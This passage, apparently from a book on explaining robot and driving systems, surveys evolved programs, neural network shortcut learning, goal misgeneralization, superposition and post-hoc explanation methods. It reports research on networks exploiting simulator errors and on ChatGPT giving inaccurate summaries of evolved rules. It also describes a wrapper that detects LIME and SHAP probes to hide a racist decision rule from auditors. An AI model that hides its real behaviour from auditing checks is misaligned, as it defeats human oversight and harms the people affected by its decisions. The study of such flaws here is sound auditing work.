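The obvious remedy is to stop programs from growing. The search can discard any offspring above a fixed size, but the developer then has to guess how large a good program needs to be. Dabhi and Chaudhary describe one way to set the limit, which is to estimate the smallest possible solution and add a margin of 50% to 200%. Simplifying programs during the search avoids that guess, but practitioners found that it can make the search settle too early on a mediocre program.

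A penalty on size, called *parsimony pressure*, replaces a program's score *f* with *f* − *c*·*s*, where *s* is its size and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the 16-part steering program above and the bare *l* − *r*, which has only 3 parts, both score 90. With *c* at 0.5, the padded version gets 82 and the bare one 88.5, so the penalty removes the padding. But suppose a different 16-part program needs all of its parts to score 90, while a cruder 3-part program scores 80. The better program still scores higher with *c* at 0.5, by 82 to 78.5, but scores lower with *c* at 1, by 74 to 77. The right value of *c* varies from problem to problem, and nobody knows it in advance.

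A harsher method gives some of the larger-than-average programs a low score without running them. This saves computing time but occasionally discards the best program in the population. Another method treats size and score as separate goals, so the search returns a range of programs, from short and crude to long and accurate, for a person to choose from.

Developers often don't choose short programs. In *Less is More*, Virgolin, Medvet and colleagues (2022) looked at a large benchmark of software that fits formulas to data. They found that several of the methods produce formulas with more than 100 components on average, which they consider, from experience, "already too large to be interpretable". They blame the usual forms of crossover and mutation, which replace or stack whole blocks of code and so work badly when programs have to stay small.

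### How readable is a formula?

Two years earlier, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, had tried to measure readability. They generated 1,000 random formulas and asked people about them in an online survey. The questions covered a formula's approximate output, the shape of its graph, and how it behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it ever becomes negative. Each question had four possible answers, and people also rated their confidence.

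They received 334 responses, with eight answers each, or 2,672 answers in all. They then grouped formulas with the same features and dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 data points. The readability of a group was its share of correct answers multiplied by the average confidence, as a percentage. The best fit was:

readability = 79.1 − 0.2·(components) − 0.5·(operations) − 3.4·(non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5·(non-arithmetic operations applied directly to one another)

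A formula's components are its variables, constants and operations, and non-arithmetic operations include sines and square roots. The formula *l* − *r* has three components, one of which is an operation, so it scores 78. The formula sin(cos(*l*)) also has three components but scores only 66. A formula using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division would need 29 components to score that low.

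I doubt many people would rather read the 29-component formula, and the fit is too loose to settle it.

It accounts for about half of the variation in the data, and its average error of 26% is larger than the gap between 78 and 66. The paper lists the small sample as a clear limitation. The respondents were recruited through university departments, Twitter and a mathematics forum on Reddit, so they were probably better at algebra than most jurors.

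Virgolin and colleagues then used the formula in place of length as the second goal in genetic programming. The resulting formulas were at least as accurate as those from minimizing length and looked more readable to the researchers, though they did not run a second survey to check. In any case, the survey tested whether people can predict what a formula will do, and someone could answer every question about *l* − *r* correctly without knowing why evolution selected it.

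### Thompson's circuit and the faulty simulator

So far the code has contained everything that matters, but an evolved design can also depend on the hardware it runs on. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit on a chip that software can rewire. He scored each candidate on the physical chip by how well it told two tones apart, and eventually got one that worked. Some of the cells in the winning circuit had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit stopped working properly when he disabled them. It also worked less well when he moved it to a different part of the same chip. The circuit relied on physical quirks of that particular piece of silicon, which don't appear on any circuit diagram.

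This is the reverse of an intron. Anyone who simplified Thompson's circuit from the diagram would have deleted parts it needed.

A search that scores programs in a simulator can likewise favor programs that exploit the simulator's errors. Hein and colleagues saw this happen with a neural network, rather than an evolved program, that had to balance a pole on a moving cart. They trained a model of the cart on 10,000 recorded movements, developed controllers on that model, and then tested them on the benchmark's own equations. The neural controller did very well on the model, but on the benchmark's equations it did worse than the typical evolved formula above a modest size. They concluded that the network had exploited inaccuracies in the model, and that the formulas were too simple to do the same.

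### The case for evolved programs

That result favours evolution, and many researchers promote genetic programming as a way to get explainable systems. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024) argues that a search which builds programs from readable parts can produce readable programs, and can pursue accuracy and simplicity at the same time. It adds that an explanation can reveal when a solution merely exploits an error in how someone set up the problem.

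Hein and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. They counted each variable, constant, addition, subtraction or multiplication as 1 point of complexity and gave other operations more, up to 5 for an if-then choice. In their easiest task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. A neural controller with a complexity of 1,581 had a penalty of 41.0 on the learned model (lower is better), compared with a median of 41.8 for evolved formulas with a complexity of 5 or more.

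Even a formula with a complexity of 1 got the car to the top, though more slowly. It sets the force equal to the car's velocity, so the engine always pushes in the direction the car is already moving. This works for the same reason that pushing a swing in the direction it is moving makes it go higher. Nobody put that reason into the program, but a reader can find it and check it against the physics instead of relying only on the program's score.

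The hardest task mimics the difficulties of controlling industrial machinery such as turbines. Part of the machine's state is hidden, so the controller has to work from the last 30 readings of six quantities, or 180 numbers. When Hein and colleagues tested both kinds of controller on the benchmark itself, evolved formulas with a complexity of 11 or more did better than the neural controller, which had a complexity of 43,617. Evolving a formula to imitate the neural controller, rather than to do the task, failed badly.

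The results are impressive but have obvious limits. The programs were tested only in simulation, against a single neural controller on each task. Their inputs were also named quantities, such as speed and load. A camera supplies perhaps a million brightness values that mean little individually, and a short formula is unlikely to find a pedestrian in them. A trained network could first turn the image into *l* and *r*, but the formula would then depend on an opaque network, just as a hand-written rule about school buses does.

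### Asking a language model to explain the program

When an evolved program is too long to read comfortably, people can ask a language model to explain it. In *Explaining Genetic Programming Trees using Large Language Models*, Maddigan, Lensen and Xue (2024) built a chatbot on top of ChatGPT to explain evolved programs that condense large datasets into a few columns. The system gives ChatGPT the evolved formulas, the meaning of the operators and some results, then opens with the request "Provide an exciting summary of the results". ChatGPT did not reliably interpret the field's abbreviations, so the system looks up research papers when a question contains an abbreviation. Maddigan, Lensen and Xue warn about hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements.

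*EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) uses ChatGPT before and after a search for rules that decide which job a factory machine should do next. ChatGPT first studies existing evolved rules and writes new ones to start the search from. After the search, it explains the best rule in plain English. Starting from ChatGPT's rules, the search found significantly better rules in three of six single-goal tests and did about as well in the others.

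The paper sets out to assess the explanations for clarity, usefulness and fidelity to the underlying logic, but it prints a sample of ChatGPT's analysis without measuring fidelity. The sample contains a mistake. According to ChatGPT, one rule "optimizes routing using slack and transport times", where slack is the time a job has to spare. The rule, printed alongside, uses six quantities, including transport time but not slack or the due date.

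Another rule in the sample contains the queue length minus itself, which is always zero. In one place, the rule adds a multiple of this zero to something else, which has no effect. In another, it takes the smaller of this zero and a second quantity, so the result can never be above zero. ChatGPT summarized the rule as one that "balances waiting time, job weight, and remaining work", without mentioning either use of the zero.

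A text search for the word "slack" would have caught the first error. More generally, one can check an explanation by searching the program for each input the explanation mentions and running a counterfactual test on that input. This takes a few lines of code, so false statements about evolved programs are much easier to expose than false statements about neural networks. However, Xu and colleagues don't report running these checks.

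### Language models that write the programs

Newer systems use a language model inside the search. The best known is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a loop in which the system samples earlier programs, has language models propose changes to them, runs the results through the evaluator and adds only the top-ranking correct ones to its collection. The language models' proposals replace random crossover and mutation.

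A language model can write code with sensible variable names and a comment above each step, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the comments can be wrong. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) counts it as a strength of AlphaEvolve that scores come from running the program rather than from anyone's opinion of it, so hallucinations can't mislead the search. But running the program doesn't check its comments. If a comment says "slow down near obstacles" and the line below it speeds the robot up, the program gets the same score as it would with an accurate comment. In this respect comments are introns, and they are more misleading than the older kind because they look like reasons for what the program does.

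Several groups have applied the approach to control. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) compares three such searches on LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, and argues that policies written as code can be "directly inspected, modified, and formally verified". That is true, but an investigator needs to know whether anyone has inspected or verified the policy in question. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes a related system, MLES, which gives the language model evidence of how earlier control programs behaved before it proposes new ones. Each change therefore has a better basis than a random swap of branches, although selection still depends on numerical measures of performance.

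Some systems evolve a written description of each rule along with its code. Evolution of Heuristics does this, according to *EvoSignal* (2026), a paper on evolving programs for traffic lights. Such a description is closer to a design reason than anything in ordinary genetic programming, because it can influence what the language model writes next. But if selection depends only on how the code performs, a wrong description attached to good code will survive.

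In *EmbodiedEvo* (2026), a coding agent revises a robot's programs while the robot carries out its task. Even if each version of the code is readable, someone who wants to know why the arm moved needs the version that was running at the time.

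## Why deep networks are hard to explain

A patient person can read even a badly bloated evolved program one part at a time, but a deep network (a neural network with many layers) has no comparable parts to read. Its connection strengths, called *weights*, are just numbers, and a robot's network may have billions of them.

### How training sets the weights

Training needs examples, such as camera recordings of a table made while a person steered a robot arm by remote control. The network receives the images and outputs a movement, and the training procedure squares the difference between that movement and the one the person commanded to get the *error*. For each weight, it calculates whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the error, then nudges all the weights at once in the directions that lower it. Researchers call this gradient descent.

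Training a real robot's neural network takes a great many small adjustments. π0.5, for example, is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) report training it for 280,000 steps on a mixture of robot recordings and web data, then for 80,000 more to specialize it in household work.

Two weights are enough to show why the result is hard to explain. Suppose a tiny network has to decide how strongly to reach to the left. Its first input, *o*, is 1 if a bottle is standing on the left of the table. Its second, *s*, is 1 if this is the table on which the demonstrators always put the bottle on the left. The output is

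reach left = *a*·*o* + *b*·*s*

In the demonstrations, *o* and *s* are either both 1 or both 0. When both are 1, the demonstrator reached left, so the correct output is 1 and the error is (*a* + *b* − 1)². When both are 0, the output is 0 whatever the weights are, so training on those demonstrations doesn't change the weights.

If both weights start at zero and each step is a tenth of the error's slope, they rise together to 0.2, then to 0.32, and settle at 0.5 each. If *a* starts at 0.6 instead, *a* settles at 0.8 and *b* at 0.2. Any pair that adds up to 1 has an error of zero. A robot with *a* at 1 and *b* at 0 reaches for the bottle, while one with *a* at 0 and *b* at 1 reaches left at that table whether or not there is a bottle. Both robots have the same error, just as *l* − *r* and 2*l* − 6 had the same score in corridors of equal width.

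The weights that training arrives at depend partly on the starting weights and partly on the size of the cues. If *s* is 3 rather than 1 at the familiar table, perhaps because the background fills most of the image, then training from zero, in smaller steps, ends with *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0.3. The table then contributes 0.9 of the output and the bottle only 0.1. If the bottle is removed, the robot still reaches left, almost as strongly as before.

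In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) suspect that something similar happens in real robots. In the large collection of robot recordings they examined, camera views differ between datasets far more than the wording of instructions does, and the policies tend to rely on the views. This is *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on a cue that accompanies the right action in training but is unrelated to the task.

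### Coins, bottles and camera angles

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the network only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the character generally ran past it to the end of the level.

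Three explanations had fitted the training equally well: "it wants the coin", "it goes right" and "it goes to the tall wall at the end". The researchers needed further experiments to favour the second over the third. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the character to find them anywhere.

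LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, includes 50 demonstrations of each task in nearly the same layout. Several vision-language-action models (VLAs) score above 90% on it. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered the scenes and instructions, and reported success rates that fell to zero. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made almost the same movement as before. They concluded that the models had memorized movements and layouts.

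That conclusion is a little too strong, at least for π0.5. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) moved the target object by measured distances, also in simulation. π0.5 succeeded in all 200 attempts with the object in its usual place. When the object was moved along one axis of the table, its success rate fell to 91% at 7 cm, 60% at 14 cm, 40% at 21 cm and 10% at 28 cm. An arm that only replayed its training would miss an object 14 cm from its usual place, so the network must have been using the object's actual position to some extent, along with its usual one. Singh and Kanjilal work for a company with a competing model, but their test setup roughly reproduced π0.5's published score when objects swapped places.

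They also found a likely flaw in the scores for changed *tasks*. The benchmark's usual software reads the instruction from a file name that stays the same when the task changes, so a robot could get the old instruction and lose marks for not following the new one. In an independent re-run, reported in an online discussion thread rather than a reviewed paper, π0.5's success on changed tasks rose from 4% to a still poor 26% once it received the right instruction.

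Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, to control a physical arm, using two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position, object and instruction. When they gave the second instruction from the first camera position, the arm tended to carry out the first instruction. It succeeded in only 20% of these mismatched trials. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, the arm stopped using camera position as a shortcut and success rose to 75%. Camera position no longer determined the right movement, so a network that relied on it alone now made errors in training, which gradient descent could correct.

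They also derived how strongly two cues are tied together when a developer merges two datasets that have no objects or viewpoints in common. On a scale where 1 means that each cue completely reveals the other, the answer is

4 / (*C* + 4)

where *C* adds up the variety of objects and viewpoints within each dataset, in bits. With one object and one viewpoint in each, *C* is 0 and the tie is 1. With four equally common objects and four equally common viewpoints in each, *C* is 8 and the tie is a third. It never reaches zero, however varied each dataset is, until the datasets share something.

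More data therefore isn't a reliable cure. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) puts the condition simply: it helps only when it adds the relevant variation. Xing and colleagues even made things worse by adding variety. They raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own, and one model's success on new combinations dropped to zero. (Other researchers try to change what the network learns from the same data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trains the network to predict what comes next in a form that leaves out details such as the camera angle.)

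These experimenters all knew which cue to break because they had set it up or guessed it. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they could not identify the particular shortcuts in policies trained on very large mixed datasets.

### Several meanings in one number

If training won't reveal which cue a network uses, one might look for it in the network's *activations*, the numbers its units pass to one another as it processes an image. Some units stand for a single feature, such as "pedestrian" or "wet road". Many others probably don't because of superposition, in which a network fits in more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction across several units.

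Suppose a network has two units and needs to keep track of three features: a pedestrian, a wet road and a tunnel. It can represent them as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

- pedestrian = (1, 0)
- wet road = (−0.5, 0.87)
- tunnel = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's arrow, number by number, and adds up the results. The total is 1 if the activations match that arrow and −0.5 if they match either of the others, because −0.5 is the overlap between two different arrows. The layer then replaces negative totals with zero.

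| Present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Pedestrian reads | Wet road reads | Tunnel reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian, tunnel | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, the scheme works perfectly, because the two overlaps of −0.5 become zero. With two present, each reads 0.5 because the other cancels half its strength. With all three, the arrows cancel completely, so a pedestrian on a wet road in a tunnel has the same representation as an empty dry road.

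Training produces such a fragile arrangement because it rarely causes errors. If each of the three features is present in one moment out of a hundred, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about three moments out of ten thousand. The error from those moments is small compared with the benefit of representing a third feature, but accidents also tend to happen when features combine in rare ways.

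Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed this in very small networks that had to compress artificial features into fewer units and then recover them. With five features and two units, the result depended on how often the features occurred. When they were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers warn that it is "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks. Real networks have thousands of units, which leaves room for a huge number of arrows at nearly right angles, so each overlap can be much smaller than in the example.

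An investigator with a complete log of a network's activations would still have trouble interpreting it. If unit 1 shows 0.5, there may be a pedestrian in a tunnel, or a faint sign of a pedestrian with no tunnel. Unit 2's activation would distinguish the two cases, but only for someone who already knew which direction in activation space represents each concept, and the network doesn't come with a list of these directions.

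### Modular and end-to-end designs

One way round this is to build the robot so that it must produce the important quantities in a form engineers can read. A *modular* driving system has separate programs for detection, prediction and planning. Each passes its results to the next in an agreed format, in messages such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, walking left", and engineers can log them all. After an accident, they can at least find out whether the car failed to detect the pedestrian, misjudged where she was going, or chose a bad path around her.

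An *end-to-end* system is a single network, trained as a whole, that turns camera images into steering and braking. Developers have a good reason to want one. With a separate planner, the message about the pedestrian leaves out which way she was looking, so the planner can't use that information. But an end-to-end system has no agreed place where "pedestrian" has to appear, and any trace of her may be in superposition with other things.

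Engineers saw the difficulty early, when cars driven by end-to-end systems were mostly research demonstrations. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* paraphrased Karl Iagnemma, an MIT research scientist who had founded the robotaxi company nuTonomy, as saying that such a system would be difficult to interrogate. It also quoted him calling the system a "black-box algorithm" whose output is "a fairly inscrutable function".

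The robotaxis on the road in 2026 don't all fit that description. Waymo blamed a change in its prediction method for the school bus passes, which implies that its engineers can examine the predictions. The car that sent a remote agent a question about a bus's signals must also have had some explicit way of representing that question. These outputs could come from separate programs or from one large network, since developers can train a single network to output predictions as an intermediate step. Developers are moving towards larger learned systems. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a transition from rule-based driving to large driving models, and describes humanoid robots as converging on end-to-end policies too.

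A readable intermediate output is useful only if the robot acts on it. Singh and Kanjilal's own policy, RageVLA, is a good test of this because it combines the two designs. One part converts the camera image into a list of objects and their positions, typically accurate to within 3 mm. A second part takes the list, along with compressed versions of the images and the instruction, and outputs movements.

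When researchers shuffled the positions in the list and left the camera images alone, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy was clearly using the list. When they removed the list altogether, success stayed at 96.5% in the usual layouts but fell to 69% when objects were in swapped places. The policy had learned to follow the list when it was there and to rely on the images when it was missing. An investigator who only tried deleting the list in the usual layouts would have wrongly concluded that it didn't matter. The same problem arises with the braking rule, where removing either the pedestrian or the wet road changes nothing.

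We can also explain a modular system's decisions only as far as we can explain its modules. If the detector is a trained network and misses the pedestrian, the log will show the miss but not its cause.

### From random noise to a movement

π0.5 is close to the end-to-end extreme. Its network sends target positions to the arms 50 times a second, and simple controllers carry them out. There is no separate program to plan the path or check for collisions, so there is no second opinion to find in a log.

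The model has two parts. The larger is the *vision-language backbone*, which its developers trained on images and text from the web before it controlled any robot. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) gives its size as 400 million weights for images and 2.6 billion for language. The backbone cuts each image into patches and converts the patches, the words of the instruction and the robot's joint positions into lists of numbers. If someone tells the robot to put the dishes in the sink, the backbone first writes a smaller task such as "pick up the plate".

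The second part, the *action expert*, has 300 million weights and produces the movements. It works from the smaller task rather than the original command. A person can read the phrase describing that task, but the phrase doesn't specify how the arm should approach the plate, and the numbers that determine the approach have no labels.

NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots has the same two parts. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a version with 2.2 billion weights, 1.34 billion of them in the backbone. The way the parts connect varies between models. In π0.5, the action expert uses the backbone's numbers layer by layer. In the newer GR00T N1.7, the action module takes in the backbone's finished output through dedicated layers, and by default only some of these use the words of the instruction. Neither arrangement guarantees a clear separation between understanding and control. In *Mechanistic Interpretability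 for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found traces of movement commands in every layer of two other VLAs.

The action expert starts with random numbers and corrects them over several rounds until they form a *chunk*, a short sequence of movements. π0.5 takes 10 rounds, while GR00T N1 takes 4 and produces 16 movements in about 64 milliseconds.

The method is called *flow matching*. In training, the procedure takes a demonstrated chunk *x*₁ and some random noise *x*₀, picks a number *t* between 0 and 1, and blends them:

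*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)·*x*₀ + *t*·*x*₁

At *t* = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the demonstration. The network receives the blend, the value of *t* and the backbone's numbers, and has to output the velocity *x*₁ − *x*₀, which is the direction from the noise to the demonstration. (Black and colleagues and *GR00T N1* print this difference the other way round, which would point the robot back towards the noise if one followed it literally.)

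In an example with a single number, the demonstrator moved the gripper 8 cm to the right, so *x*₁ is 8. If the noise is −2, the velocity is 10, and adding a quarter of it in each of four rounds moves the value from −2 to 0.5, 3, 5.5 and then 8. If the noise is 1, the velocity is 7, and the rounds still end at 8. When the demonstrations contain only one way to do something, the noise hardly affects the result.

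With a cup in the way, half the demonstrators went 8 cm to the right of it (+8) and half went 8 cm to the left (−8). A network trained to minimize squared error in a single step would output the average, zero, and the robot would hit the cup. Flow matching avoids this. A network that has learned it perfectly takes every positive starting number to 8 and every negative one to −8, so one run can go right and the next left even though the scene, the instruction and the weights are the same.

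The arm went left rather than right because a random number was below zero. This is a true cause, but practically nobody would find it a satisfying explanation. If the arm knocked over a glass on the left, its owner probably wants to know why going left was an option at all, and that depends on the demonstrations and on whether the network detected the glass.

New randomness also enters throughout a task. RageVLA, which also uses flow matching, plans 20 movements, carries out 10, then plans again from fresh noise, so two runs that begin alike can drift apart. To repeat a run exactly, an investigator needs the random numbers as well as the images. Without the random numbers, the investigator can only run the scene many times and compare how often something happens. Singh and Kanjilal's figures each come from 200 runs, so they have a margin of error of up to seven percentage points either way.

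### Evolved programs and deep networks compared

Training and evolution share a basic weakness in that both select behaviour by a score without specifying the reason behind it. They differ in what people can examine afterwards.

| | Evolved programs | Deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Often a few parts to a few hundred | Thousands to billions of weights, and about 3.3 billion in π0.5 |
| Readable units | Named inputs and familiar operations, some of them inert | Activations without labels, which may each carry several features |
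| Randomness | In the search, but rarely in the finished program | In training, and in many VLAs also in every new chunk of movements |
| Memory | Past readings appear by name if the program uses them | π0.5 works from current images, while some other networks carry unlabelled numbers forward |
| What an auditor can do | Simplify the program, solve it for a given output, prove that an input has no effect | Change an input and rerun many times, or experiment on the activations |

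These are tendencies, and the inputs often matter more than the method. A small network with six named inputs could well be easier to audit than an evolved program with thousands of parts.

For kitchen robots now in development, though, the gap is wide. Reading π0.5's weights at one a second would take more than a century. An auditor can check whether an evolved program uses an object's usual position by searching the program for that input. If the input is absent and nothing else could stand in for it, the program doesn't use the position. For π0.5, 200 runs with the object 14 cm out of place give a success rate only for that distance on those ten tasks, and the auditor needs a new set of runs to test 21 cm.

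## Explanations made from outside the model

Running a robot hundreds of times to learn about one cue is slow, and most people who ask why a robot did something want to know about one decision. Researchers have therefore developed methods that produce a *post-hoc explanation*, which is an account of a single decision made by a finished model. Some of these methods use the network's weights, but they all describe the decision in terms of inputs and outputs, not the steps in between.

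An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the action, and *plausible* if it merely sounds right. "The network follows the edges of the road" would have been a plausible explanation of how Pomerleau's Humvee steered, but a faithful one would have to include the grass beside the road, which the network relied on.

An explanation can even predict a model's outputs well without being faithful. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, imagines a program that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has used, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race alone. It would then explain that someone is likely to be arrested "because they are black", although the program never used race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a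 model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. (ProPublica's finding about unequal error rates doesn't rely on that model.)

### Four ways to explain one decision

A *saliency map* colours the parts of an image that matter most to a network's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several versions. The simplest calculates the gradient, or how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. When a network is already certain, slight changes may do nothing, so the gradient can miss pixels that matter a lot. Integrated Gradients is meant to fix this. It starts from a baseline, such as a black image, fades in the real image and adds up the gradients along the way. GradCAM calculates gradients for a late layer of the network that still keeps a coarse map of the image.

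LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each and looks for a simple model that imitates the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, give the quantity it minimizes:

Σ π(*x*′)·[*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′)]² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the black box and *g* is the imitation, usually a weighted sum of the inputs. The formula sums over the altered copies *x*′, and π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Ω penalizes complicated imitations. The fitted imitation is called a *local surrogate model*, and its weights serve as the explanation.

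SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. The players here are the model's inputs, and the score of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|!·(*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

There are *n* inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when those inputs keep their actual values and the others take values from a baseline. The score for *i* is the average change in output when *i* switches from baseline values to its actual value, taken over every possible order of switching the inputs. The scores always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline average.

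Finally, a *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that he would have received the loan if he had earned €10,000 more. Barceló and colleagues call the smallest such change the "minimum change required", and it is hard to find for some networks.

### Two braking robots

Suppose one robot brakes if either its camera or its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) detects a person, and another brakes only if both do. A person steps out, both sensors on each robot detect them, and both robots brake. Lawyers would ask a "but for" question, which here is whether each robot would have braked but for the camera's detection. The first robot would have, because its lidar also detected the person, but the second would not.

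SHAP gives the either-sensor robot and the both-sensor robot the same scores if its baseline is "nothing detected". It averages what each sensor adds over the two possible orders of switching the sensors on. In the either-sensor robot, the camera adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, because the lidar has already triggered the brakes. In the both-sensor robot, the camera adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second. The camera therefore averages 0.5 in both robots, and so does the lidar.

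With a different baseline, in which each sensor detects someone half the time, independently of the other, the camera scores 0.125 in the either-sensor robot and 0.375 in the both-sensor robot. These scores distinguish the two robots, but they also depend on the traffic in the baseline. If the either-sensor robot's baseline comes from a quiet road, where each sensor detects someone 10% of the time, its camera scores 0.405. That is higher than the 0.375 for the both-sensor robot on its busier street, even though only the both-sensor robot needed its camera to brake.

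LIME's result depends on how much distant copies count. If all four combinations of detections count equally, each sensor gets a weight of 0.5 in each robot. If the actual input and the copies that differ from it by one detection count far more than the remaining copy, each sensor gets a weight of about 0 in the either-sensor robot and about 1 in the both-sensor robot, which matches the "but for" answers.

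| Method | Question it answers | Either-sensor robot | Both-sensor robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, with confident detections | Would a slight change to this input change the output? | No for each sensor | No for each sensor |
| LIME, all combinations equal | Which weighted sum best imitates the model? | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| SHAP, baseline of no detections | How should the inputs share the difference from the baseline? | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
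| Counterfactual explanation | What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Remove both detections | Remove either detection |

SHAP's 0.5 correctly describes how credit is shared, but an investigator who treats it as the answer to the "but for" question is making an error.

### Saliency maps of a scrambled network

Adebayo and colleagues suspected that people were judging saliency maps by how sensible they looked. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced, so they replaced the weights of trained image-recognition networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working back through the layers.

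The gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random, and so did its combination with GradCAM. Integrated Gradients was in between. Its map of one photograph still showed a recognizable bird after much of the network was random, but no longer matched the original map in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

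They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures. So a map that neatly outlines a pedestrian isn't evidence that the car's network recognized her.

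*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* disputes how much the tests prove. When an image contains a single object, there may be little else for a map to highlight, whichever network it comes from. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with several objects and trained networks to label them by one object or another. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Failing the original test therefore doesn't show that a method is useless for every task. (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both randomization tests to networks that locate objects, which is closer to what a driverless car needs.)

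A more direct check is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much the model's output worsens. *Saliency-R1* (2026) did this for a model that answers questions about images, using 1,000 images from each of three collections. On one collection, deleting the top 5% of pixels ranked by the paper's own method degraded the output more than deleting those ranked by any of six older methods, with a score 5.46% lower than the next best. This is a counterfactual test on a group of pixels, so it gives evidence that those pixels mattered.

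A saliency map shows which parts of an image mattered to a model's decision, but not how they mattered. Rudin shows two maps of the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which hides this problem.

### Hiding a racist rule

LIME and SHAP both depend on running the model on altered inputs, which often look unlike the inputs it receives in use. Slack and colleagues used this difference to hide a blatantly racist program's bias from both methods.

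Their program used ProPublica's data on 6,172 defendants in Florida and labelled African-Americans as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk. They then trained a detector to recognize the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. They combined the two in a wrapper that applied the racist rule when an input looked real and based its answer on an irrelevant, made-up feature when the input looked artificial.

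When the wrapper used one made-up feature, LIME ranked that feature first for every defendant in the test set. The wrapped program still made the same decisions as the racist one on all the real data. The attack worked less well on SHAP. The wrapper removed race from first place for 84% of defendants, or 67% when it used two made-up features, and it reproduced only 91% of the racist program's decisions. Slack and colleagues attribute SHAP's resistance to the rule that its scores must add up, which tends to spread credit over several features. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack.

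Only a dishonest robot maker would build such a wrapper, but the weakness also affects honest makers. To test whether a pedestrian affected the robot's decision, a method might cover her with a grey rectangle in the image. The network has probably never encountered an image like that, so its response may be a poor guide to how it behaves on an empty street.

### How a score of zero misleads

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even when no one is trying to manipulate the explanation (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022).

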